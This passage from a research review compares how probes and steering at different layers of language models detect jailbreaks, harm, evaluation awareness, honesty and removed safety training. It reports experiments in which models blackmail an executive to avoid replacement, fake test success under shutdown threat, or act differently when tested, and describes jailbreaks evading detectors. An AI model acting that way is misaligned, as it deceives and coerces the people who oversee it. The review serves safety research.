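where d is the cosine distance, or 1 minus the cosine similarity. Subtracting the second distance is meant to remove differences that come only from wording.

For ordinary harmful requests, s rose from about 0.002 at the first layer to a peak between layers 75 and 77, then fell by only 6% to 13%, to about 0.35 at the last layer. For jailbreaks, s peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51%. Layer 66 is more than four fifths of the way through the model, although Hoffend describes this as a signal in the middle layers that later declines. One interpretation in the post is that the model detects the jailbreak and something in the late layers overrides the detection.

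This seems to contradict the steady rise in HERALD. The two studies use models of different sizes, and HERALD's published paths come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also read activations at different tokens. HERALD uses the last token of the prompt, while Hoffend adds a space after the chat template and reads the activation there. The most important difference is what the two studies measure.

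HERALD projects each prompt on a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Hoffend's score counts any difference between two prompts, whether or not it relates to harm. In the published example of a jailbreak set, the base prompt makes the same request as the variant, without the disguise. If the other sets follow this pattern, the score measures the effect of the disguise, not of the harm. Both versions could move steadily along a harm direction while becoming more alike, for instance because the model is preparing the same response to each. HERALD's projection would then rise while Hoffend's score fell.

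The score s can also fall because the paraphrase moves away from the base prompt. If the distance from base to variant stays at 0.30 while the distance from base to paraphrase grows from 0.10 to 0.20, s halves from 0.20 to 0.10.

A second measure in the post gives little support to the idea that the model recognises harm early and suppresses it late. Hoffend subtracted the average s after layer 50 from the average s up to layer 20. The result was below −0.03 in 286 of the 300 sets, so in those sets the late layers separated the prompts more than the early ones did. Only 14 sets remain, so at least 46 of the 60 jailbreak sets must follow this pattern. Hoffend acknowledges that the unusual format of jailbreaks could explain their paths, and proposes testing harmless requests in the same format.

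### Harm recognised but not acted on

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, argue more firmly that models represent harm in jailbreaks but fail to act on it. They call this the *recognition–enforcement gap*. In seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, they trained probes with one hidden layer on the last token's activation, then tested how well the probes detected harmful texts with and without disguises. Disguises that changed the framing of a text reduced refusals by 41% but lowered the performance of probes in the middle layers by only 6%. The paper does not break these figures down by model.

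The training data make it doubtful that the probes detect harm in general. The harmful examples were 1,000 captions of sexually explicit images, and the harmless ones were 1,000 sentences an OpenAI model wrote about happy home life. A probe could separate these by topic alone. In Qwen3-4B, the probes separated them well from the first layer, which would be early for the model to judge whether a request is harmful.

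A test on more varied texts strengthens this doubt. Liu and colleagues combined several layers into a detector called Sentinel and tested it on harmful and harmless texts. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it had a recall of 99.1%, a precision of 84.9% and an accuracy of 84.3%. These figures imply that about 844 of every 1,000 texts were harmful and 156 harmless, and that the detector flagged about 837 of the harmful texts and 149 of the harmless ones. It therefore wrongly flagged about 96% of harmless texts, and labelling every text harmful would have been just as accurate.

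A probe with this weakness could keep flagging disguised requests only because they do not resemble sentences about home life. The same problem affects the finding that probes in the Llama model flagged 91.1% of the prompts in a jailbreak collection. Zhao and colleagues compared harmful requests that models accepted with harmless requests that models refused, and their comparison is better evidence that a model can represent harm without refusing.

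Liu and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each harmful text and its disguised version. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, the similarity for texts with a changed framing was 0.7 to 0.8 from the earliest layers, stayed fairly stable in the middle layers, and fell below 0.6 after layer 25. They conclude that the late layers override refusal.

However, each pair contains a text that the model refuses and a version designed to get an answer. If the disguise works, the late activations should diverge because the model is about to begin two different responses, regardless of which layer determined them. This could also explain why the activations move apart in the late layers here, while Hoffend's score for jailbreaks falls. One test would be to sort the pairs in both experiments by whether the model gave the same kind of response to both versions.

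Using several layers made detection more robust. When Liu and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew how the detector worked, the attacker evaded the single-layer version every time but the multi-layer version in at most 58% of cases.

### Paths across tokens as well as layers

All these paths follow a single token, but harm may be easier to detect earlier in the prompt. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "cake". They copied a token's activations at three consecutive layers from the harmful run into the harmless run and checked whether the model then refused. They did this for every token and layer in 40 pairs and aligned the results at the word that differed.

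Copying the activation at the harmful word caused refusals even in early layers. At the tokens just after it, copying had almost no effect in early layers but the strongest effect in the middle layers. The effect weakened at later tokens and partly recovered at the last one. Copying worked best in deeper layers for tokens further from the harmful word. Hu and colleagues call this pattern a *refusal trajectory* and argue that detectors limited to the last token miss the strongest part of the signal.

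The pattern may not be specific to refusal. A copied activation can carry the information that the question is about a bomb, while the decision to refuse may form only later. In a short question, the token after the harmful word is often the question mark that ends the instruction. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at this position group by whether the request is harmful rather than by whether the model refuses it.

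The effect at the last token could also be weaker because Hu and colleagues count only complete refusals as successes. At the last layer, that token's activation fully determines the first token of the answer, but later tokens also depend on the rest of the prompt, which is still harmless. In some runs the model began with "I'm", as in a refusal, and continued with "happy".

The argument for reading earlier tokens does not depend only on these experiments. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so text added after a request cannot change the activations at the request's tokens, and a detector that reads those tokens still has the original signal. HERALD reads only the last token, and its F1 in Llama fell from 86.3 to 81.5 when 200 harmless tokens followed the prompt.

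Hu and colleagues built SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator), a detector that reads the activations of many tokens across a window of layers. They trained it on ordinary safety data after removing prompts marked as jailbreaks, and set its threshold to flag 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Across several model families, SALO detected more than 85% of attacks that add optimised text after a request and more than 97% of attacks that automatically rewrite the prompt. Without a detector, Mistral-7B resisted 44.6% of the added-text attacks and 3.2% of the rewriting attacks, while Llama-3.1-8B resisted 88.3% and 54.4%, respectively.

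Rewriting a prompt can change the activations at every token, so the high detection rate for rewritten prompts needs a different explanation from the one for added text. SALO may detect harm that remains after rewriting, or the style of the rewritten prompts. XSTest cannot distinguish these explanations because its harmless prompts resemble direct harmful requests, not disguised ones. Applying the same rewriting to harmless requests would show how often SALO flags the disguise alone.

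## Layers where a concept can be read and layers where it can be steered

Detectors such as SALO only read activations, but researchers also use layer profiles to decide where to change them. In 2026, an independent researcher tested how well this works in OLMo-3-32B, a base model with 64 layers, using 135 prompts that each had a more and a less considerate response. At each of five layers, the researcher trained a linear probe on last-token activations to distinguish the two kinds of response, then removed the components of the probe's direction that reflected length or sentiment. To steer the model, the researcher added a direction to the residual stream during generation, scaled to the typical activation norm at that layer.

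| Layer | Separation on held-out examples | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.000 | No separate result given |
| 24 | 1.000 | Worked cleanly at 0.5 to 1 times the activation's length |
| 32 | 1.000 | Worked at moderate strength, but reversed or became unstable at high strength |
| 40 and 48 | 1.000 | Mostly none |

These are strong interventions. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the activation turns the activation by 45°, and adding a perpendicular vector half that length turns it by 27°.

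The evidence comes from a forum post by a single author, who steered only one model and had not finished collecting blind human ratings of the steered text. Steering towards inconsiderate text also worked less well, and the model often drifted back to considerate text or broke down. Even if the steering results change, the best layer for steering could not have been chosen from the probe scores, because they were the same at every layer.

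Researchers use layer profiles to choose a layer for steering or monitoring, and to decide whether to examine attention, the MLPs or the residual stream. Some also use them to check whether a model's safety training is intact. Profiles are most directly relevant to monitoring, which requires only a signal that can be read and that still works on new prompts.

### Why a readable direction may not steer

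Steering depends on what the rest of the model computes from an activation. If y is the score of some output word, adding a small vector αd at layer l changes it by approximately

α × d·g(l)

where g(l) is the gradient, which lists how much y changes per unit of change in each entry of the activation. A probe's accuracy depends on how the activations of the two groups are distributed, and g(l) does not enter into it.

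Suppose the residual stream has only two entries. From layer 10 onwards, the first entry is 1 for considerate text and −1 for inconsiderate text. At layer 20, an MLP copies this value into the second entry, and only the second entry affects the output. A probe that reads the first entry is always right at both layer 15 and layer 30. Adding to that entry at layer 15 changes the copy and therefore the output, but adding to it at layer 30 doesn't affect the output because the MLP has already run.

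In this example, the difference-in-means direction at layer 30 would still steer the model, because it includes both entries. So a failure to steer can be due to the direction rather than the layer. In OLMo-3-32B, difference-in-means and LDA directions fitted to the same data had cosine similarities of only 0.40 to 0.44 with the probe's direction. The probe's direction steered best of the three, but many other directions could separate the same examples.

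Steering at layers 40 and 48 had no effect, probably because few later modules respond to the direction. This is consistent with Weng and colleagues' experiments on refusal, in which resetting MLPs in the middle layers could have a larger effect than resetting those near the end. The growth of the residual stream cannot explain the result, because the researcher scaled the added vector to each layer's activations.

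### Decisions to blackmail or cheat

Two other forum posts, each by a single author and about a single model, applied the same comparison to misconduct. In the first, Gemma 3 12B plays an AI assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that an executive is having an affair. Given the same prompt each time, the model blackmailed the executive in about two thirds of runs. The single prompt is a strength of the design because the probe cannot succeed by detecting differences between prompts.

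The author verified 83 blackmail runs by hand, matched them with runs in which the model did not blackmail, and trained a probe at each of the 48 layers. The author also repeated the procedure with shuffled labels and corrected for testing many layers. With about 180 runs, an uninformative probe's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. If the layers were independent, the best of 48 such probes would typically reach about 0.60, so an uncorrected peak of that height would not be evidence of a signal.

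After the correction, no layer's probe predicted the model's decision at the point where its reasoning first raised the option of using the affair. At the end of the reasoning, probes could read the decision from fairly early layers onwards, starting at about layer 10, with a peak AUROC of about 0.74 around layer 19.

The author concludes that the model forms its decision while it reasons. However, a sample of this size could miss a weak early signal. By the end of its reasoning, the model has written hundreds of words that may reveal its plan, and the probe may be reading those words. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained only on the text of the reasoning would show how much the activations add.

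Steering with the probe's difference-in-means direction had little effect. At the three layers tested, blackmail fell from 67% to between 53% and 60%. With 15 to 20 runs per condition, these drops are within the noise, but the experiment could easily have missed a true reduction of 20 percentage points. Removing the direction from every layer reduced blackmail to zero only because the model produced gibberish.

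The author then computed a direction from calm to desperate text, using 20 pairs of sentences that described the same situation. Steering with it at layer 16 had a much larger effect:

| Steering | Blackmail | Coherent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Towards calm, strength 2 | 0% | 73% |
| Towards calm, strength 1 | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Towards desperate, strength 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Towards desperate, strength 2 | 0% | 7% |
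| Four random directions, strength 2 | 0% | 0% |

The fall to 13% is large even for a small sample. The rise to 80% could be chance, since it amounts to about two more runs out of 15. The random directions show why coherence needs its own column, since a model can't produce blackmail if its output is incoherent. There was no random control at strength 1, where the clearest result occurred.

The desperate direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with the decision direction, so it is surprising that only one of them steered the model. The original analysis describes the difference between them as the remaining 25%, which understates it. If both vectors have length 1, the part of one perpendicular to the other has length √(1 − 0.75²), or about 0.66. This part could contain most of what affects the model's behaviour. The experiment also used different layers and strengths for the two directions,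 which could explain the result instead. Steering with the shared and perpendicular parts separately, at one layer and with equal lengths, would help distinguish these explanations.

In the cheating study, Gemma-2-2B plays a coding assistant that has failed seven times and faces shutdown if its eighth attempt fails, but it can fake a success. Without steering, it cheated in 26% of runs. Adding a direction for calm and confidence at layer 17 raised cheating to 44%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 4%, so calm text does not always go with good conduct. In a second scenario, where the model could copy a stored answer, every steering condition lowered cheating, whatever its direction. Steering may have disrupted the model rather than changed its mood.

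Probes on the activations before the answer reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 when every condition, meaning a combination of scenario and steering, appeared in both the training and test sets. On conditions left out of training, they fell to near chance at every layer from 4 to 24, because they had learned to recognise the conditions. Suppose the model cheats in 50% of runs in one condition and 5% in another, with equally many runs in each. A probe that scores every run in the first condition above every run in the second has an AUROC of about 0.78, even if it cannot tell which runs within a condition will cheat. Choosing a monitoring layer by such a score would select the layer that best identifies the condition.

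Probes were also trained on the answers themselves, and their directions were subtracted while the model wrote. In five of six tests, this changed cheating by no more than 10 percentage points, although any single test could have missed an effect of 20 points. A direction derived from stories about authorised and unauthorised agents worked better. In seven of nine conditions, cheating differed by 14 to 52 points between the two ends of the steering range.

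The author attributes the contrast to the type of intervention, arguing that adding directions works and suppressing them does not. But the successful and unsuccessful directions also came from different data, so separating these explanations would require adding the probe directions and suppressing the story directions under the same conditions. The absolute rates are uncertain too, because two AI judges agreed only moderately on which answers counted as cheating (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). The forum automatically rejected this post under its rule against text written with a language model.

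### Layer profiles of evaluation awareness

A model that behaves well only when it is being tested would undermine safety evaluations, so researchers have looked for *evaluation awareness*, a difference in activations between test prompts and prompts from ordinary use. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction from each of six datasets at every layer of an 80-layer model. Of the resulting 480 probes, they kept the best one for each dataset by AUROC on a separate benchmark. They compared the probes with random directions and with simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens.

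*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) reports that the best probes were around layers 23 and 24, about 30% of the way through the model. A later comparison of 35 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), found a median best layer at 46% of depth. The highest AUROC was 0.860, at layer 6 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that the depth of the peak changes with model size, so a layer chosen in a small model may not suit a larger one.

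The last of these studies computes each direction from answer tokens but scores each prompt by averaging over the prompt's own tokens. It warns that the sign of the score may therefore not mean what it seems to. A layer with an AUROC of 0.15 separates the groups better than one with 0.80 once the sign is reversed to give 0.85, but a search for the peak layer by highest AUROC would miss it.

The strongest reason for caution is that test prompts often have a distinctive format, such as multiple-choice options, and a probe may detect that format instead of the evaluation context. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separated the two by using all four combinations of format (benchmark or casual) and context (evaluation or deployment). At every layer, standard probes classified more than 94% of the deployment prompts in benchmark format as evaluations. Probes trained on data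 where format and context were unrelated did learn to distinguish the contexts at every layer. A layer-by-layer profile from the standard probes would therefore show where the model represents format.

Neither type of probe reliably detects tests in general. Both classified every AdvBench and HarmBench prompt as deployment, even though these are safety benchmarks. The format problem also affects *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, which uses the layer 23 probe to guide how it rewrites test prompts to be more natural. If the probe responds to format, removing the format will lower its score whether or not the model still represents the prompt as a test.

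Steering at a layer where a concept could be read well had little effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* added its evaluation direction at a single layer in three models, and a behavioural measure changed by no more than 0.017 AUROC. This is limited evidence that the models do not use the direction, because adding it at other layers might have had a larger effect.

Choosing the layer again for each readout is a sensible precaution. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this for ten probes at each token position, selecting the layers in the original model and then applying the probes to a modified version. Such a transfer needs checking, since Llorente-Saguer found that a direction from the Gemma-3 base model missed most harmful requests in the tuned model.

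### Steering many layers at once

If a concept's effect is spread over many layers, adding a direction at one layer may be less effective than making smaller additions at several. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) tested this on seven instruction-tuned models in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*. They used MASK, a benchmark that distinguishes dishonesty from ignorance by first eliciting a model's belief and then checking whether the model contradicts it under pressure.

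They told each model to act honestly or dishonestly, recorded the difference between its last-token activations, and took the main direction of these differences at each layer. They then added each layer's direction with a weight of

α(l) = exp(−(l − μ)² / (2σ²))

where μ is the layer with the greatest weight and σ sets how widely the steering spreads. If μ is 16 and σ is 4, layer 16 has a weight of 1, layers 12 and 20 have 0.61, and layers 8 and 24 have 0.14. For comparison, they also searched for the best single layer and strength. The honesty scores were:

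| Model | No steering | One layer | Many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |

Steering many layers was better in six of the seven models, with Mistral as the exception. In the two larger Qwen models, steering a single layer made honesty worse.

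Part of the advantage could come from stronger steering overall. With σ at 4, the weights add up to about 10, while the best single-layer setting in Llama-3.1-8B had a strength of 2. Vectors added at successive layers also accumulate in the residual stream. Góral and colleagues tested this explanation in two models by keeping the total strength fixed and changing only how it was distributed across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the bell-shaped schedule scored 38.0, a random distribution 27.6 and an equal one 24.3. In Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 33.9, 29.8 and 31.2 respectively.

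Concentrating the same total in a block of layers around the best single layer gave the worst results, 11.9 in Llama and 23.9 in Qwen, both below the scores without steering. The best layer for a small intervention is therefore not necessarily a good centre for a large one. The size of the bell-shaped schedule's advantage is less certain, because Góral and colleagues tuned it on a quarter of MASK and reported results on the whole benchmark.

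The best single layer for steering Llama-3.1-8B was layer 10, while Long and colleagues' probes for the required answer peaked around layer 14 in the same model. The two studies used different tasks, but we would expect this order if steering works best before later layers have used the information. Probe results might then suggest a range of layers to try, but finding the best one would still require steering tests.

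### Which component to read

Researchers can also use layer profiles to compare components within a layer. In a forum post, Cappelli, who has a patent pending on the method, argues for reading MLP outputs instead of the residual stream. The forum automatically rejected the post under its rule against text that relies heavily on a language model. The three single-model posts each cover one model, but Cappelli claims results from seven. He measured separation as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the average harmful and average harmless activations. At layer 16 of Phi-3-Mini, separation was 0.063 in the residual stream and 0.392 in the MLP output. Across the six models listed, it was 2 to 6.2 times as high in the MLP output as in the residual stream.

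This measure does not show how well a probe would work. Suppose both averages share a component of length 10, and another entry is 1 in one average and −1 in the other. Their cosine similarity is 99/101, so the separation is only 0.02. If we reduce the shared component to length 1, the separation rises to 1, but a probe that reads the other entry performs equally well in both cases. The residual stream contains a large component common to most prompts, so we should expect a low separation there even if a probe can read harm perfectly.

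The published code compares just eight harmful prompts with eight harmless ones on unrelated topics, such as photosynthesis, and has no held-out test. It also reads only the residual stream, so running it would not reproduce the comparison. Weng and colleagues' held-out test used matched prompts and favoured attention updates over MLP updates. It is better evidence about which module to examine, but neither study shows that one component is best for every concept.

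### Checking whether safety training is intact

Anyone can modify an open model and republish it, so a company may want to check a model's safety training before using it. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, proposes doing this from activations. The tool runs 16 pairs of prompts for each of three safety concepts, such as a request to build an explosive device and one to build a birdhouse. At each layer between 40% and 80% of depth, it projects the final-token activations on the difference-in-means direction and computes

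separation = (average harmful projection − average harmless projection) / standard deviation within the groups

It keeps the layer with the greatest separation. A model passes above 3.5, receives a warning between 2 and 3.5, and fails below 2.

Messenger measured how often each of 14 models complied with 20 harmful requests. Five of the models were copies that other developers had altered to refuse less.

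| Models | Separation on harmful content | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Six instruction-tuned models | 4.55 to 8.37 | 5% to 57% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.39 | 95% |
| Two base models | 0.48 and 0.69 | 88% and 75% |
| Three altered models | 1.32 to 3.33 | 82% to 95% |
| Two altered models that passed | 4.54 and 5.45 | 100% and 97% |

When Messenger recalculated the thresholds with each model left out in turn, the thresholds classified 10 of the 14 models correctly (71%). Separation and compliance had a correlation of −0.55, but their rank correlation was weaker and not statistically significant. The individual scores are also imprecise. With only 16 pairs, the median 95% confidence interval was 3.4 units wide, and 62% of the intervals included the passing threshold.

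Choosing a different layer would not have caught the two altered models that passed. One, derived from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had a separation of at least 4.01 at every layer between 20% and 90% of depth. The other, derived from Gemma-2-9B, had almost the same layer profile as the original. The profile measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests, and Zhao and colleagues found that a model can do this without refusing them.

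Messenger adds a second test, which compares a model's direction with that of a trusted copy. A model fails if their cosine similarity is below 0.8 or if the separation changes by more than 20%. Messenger reports that this test catches the altered Gemma model. But at the layer Messenger identifies as best for Gemma, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation fell by 15%, from 4.70 to 4.01, so the model would pass both criteria. The cosine fell as low as 0.70 at other layers. Setting a reliable threshold would require knowing how much harmless fine-tuning turns the direction, which the reported comparisons do not include. The second test also misses the altered Llama model, whose direction hardly changed.

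The base models' low scores are weak evidence for Messenger's claim that models without safety training do not represent harm distinctly. If the two groups of projections form bell curves of equal width, separations of 0.48 and 0.69 correspond to AUROCs of about 0.63 and 0.69. Llorente-Saguer's directions did far better in base models, including a smaller one from the same Llama-3.2 family, when applied to pooled activations. In a base model, the final token may be a poor place to read harm even if the information is available elsewhere in the prompt.

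### Depth in Claude models

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion. They then averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main directions of variation found in neutral text. They took most of their readings about two thirds of the way through the model.

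One study found that early layers mainly reflect the emotional content of nearby words, while later layers combine it with the wider context. In one test, a user says their marriage has been "hard" or "good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In early layers, the two versions differed most at the changed word and hardly at all during the party description. In late layers, the difference persisted into the description. In another test, a user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol. The direction for "terrified" distinguished the two doses clearly only in later layers, after the model had combined the number with the rest of the message.

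To test whether the model uses these directions, Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs from 64 activities. They then added emotion directions in the middle layers at the tokens describing half of the activities. They scored the activities from the model's choices using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. If two activities were equally preferred at first, the model would then choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely followed the correlation between the emotion's activation and the original preferences (r = 0.85). Here, reading did predict which directions would steer the model's choices, though not at which layer.

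The steering results are stronger evidence than the readings that these directions affect the model's behavior. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the reading method with static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context. Averages of these vectors identified emotions in stories on new topics, even when the stories did not name the emotion. A story about a man who has lost his job and faces arrest contains many words that often occur near "desperate". Such word associations explain the Tylenol result less easily, since only a number changes, and they do not explain the effects of steering.

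A second Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses a readout that is itself based on the effects of changing activations. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in an activation affects the final activation at that token and later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 texts to obtain a matrix J(l), and read an activation by computing

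softmax(W × norm(J(l) × h(l)))

where W is the unembedding, norm is the final normalisation and softmax converts scores to probabilities. The result, which they call the *Jacobian lens*, lists words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. If we replace J(l) with the identity matrix, we get the method that Marín and Weng and colleagues used to read words from middle layers. The Jacobian lens partly corrects its main weakness, because it can detect a direction that affects words only through later layers.

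In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens gave mostly uninterpretable words. In a middle band, it showed concepts related to what the model was working on, and in the last few layers it showed the next token. In one test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 without writing it down while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", "nine", "seven" and finally the rest of "crookedly" in successive layers. The early layers may still contain concepts, because a probe can read information there that has no consistent effect on the model's words.

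One experiment tested whether the model uses these word directions by asking it to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Replacing the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" made the model answer "rugby". Across many such swaps, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

They also split each concept's full direction into a part made from a few word directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they rescaled both parts to the same length, swapping the first part succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder in 5%. Because the remainder holds most of the variance, a probe could identify the concept from it, even though changing it barely affects what the model reports. These swaps compare parts of a direction rather than layers, so they are more direct evidence for the claim about which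 information the model reports than for the boundaries of the middle band.

Anthropic also reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using this part of its activations, it still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts but lost more complex abilities. During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could lead the model to misbehave in ways it otherwise had not. This suggests that Claude can use a representation of being tested, whereas single-layer steering had negligible effects in the three open models. The models, directions and interventions all differed, so we cannot tell which difference made evaluation awareness easier to influence in Claude.
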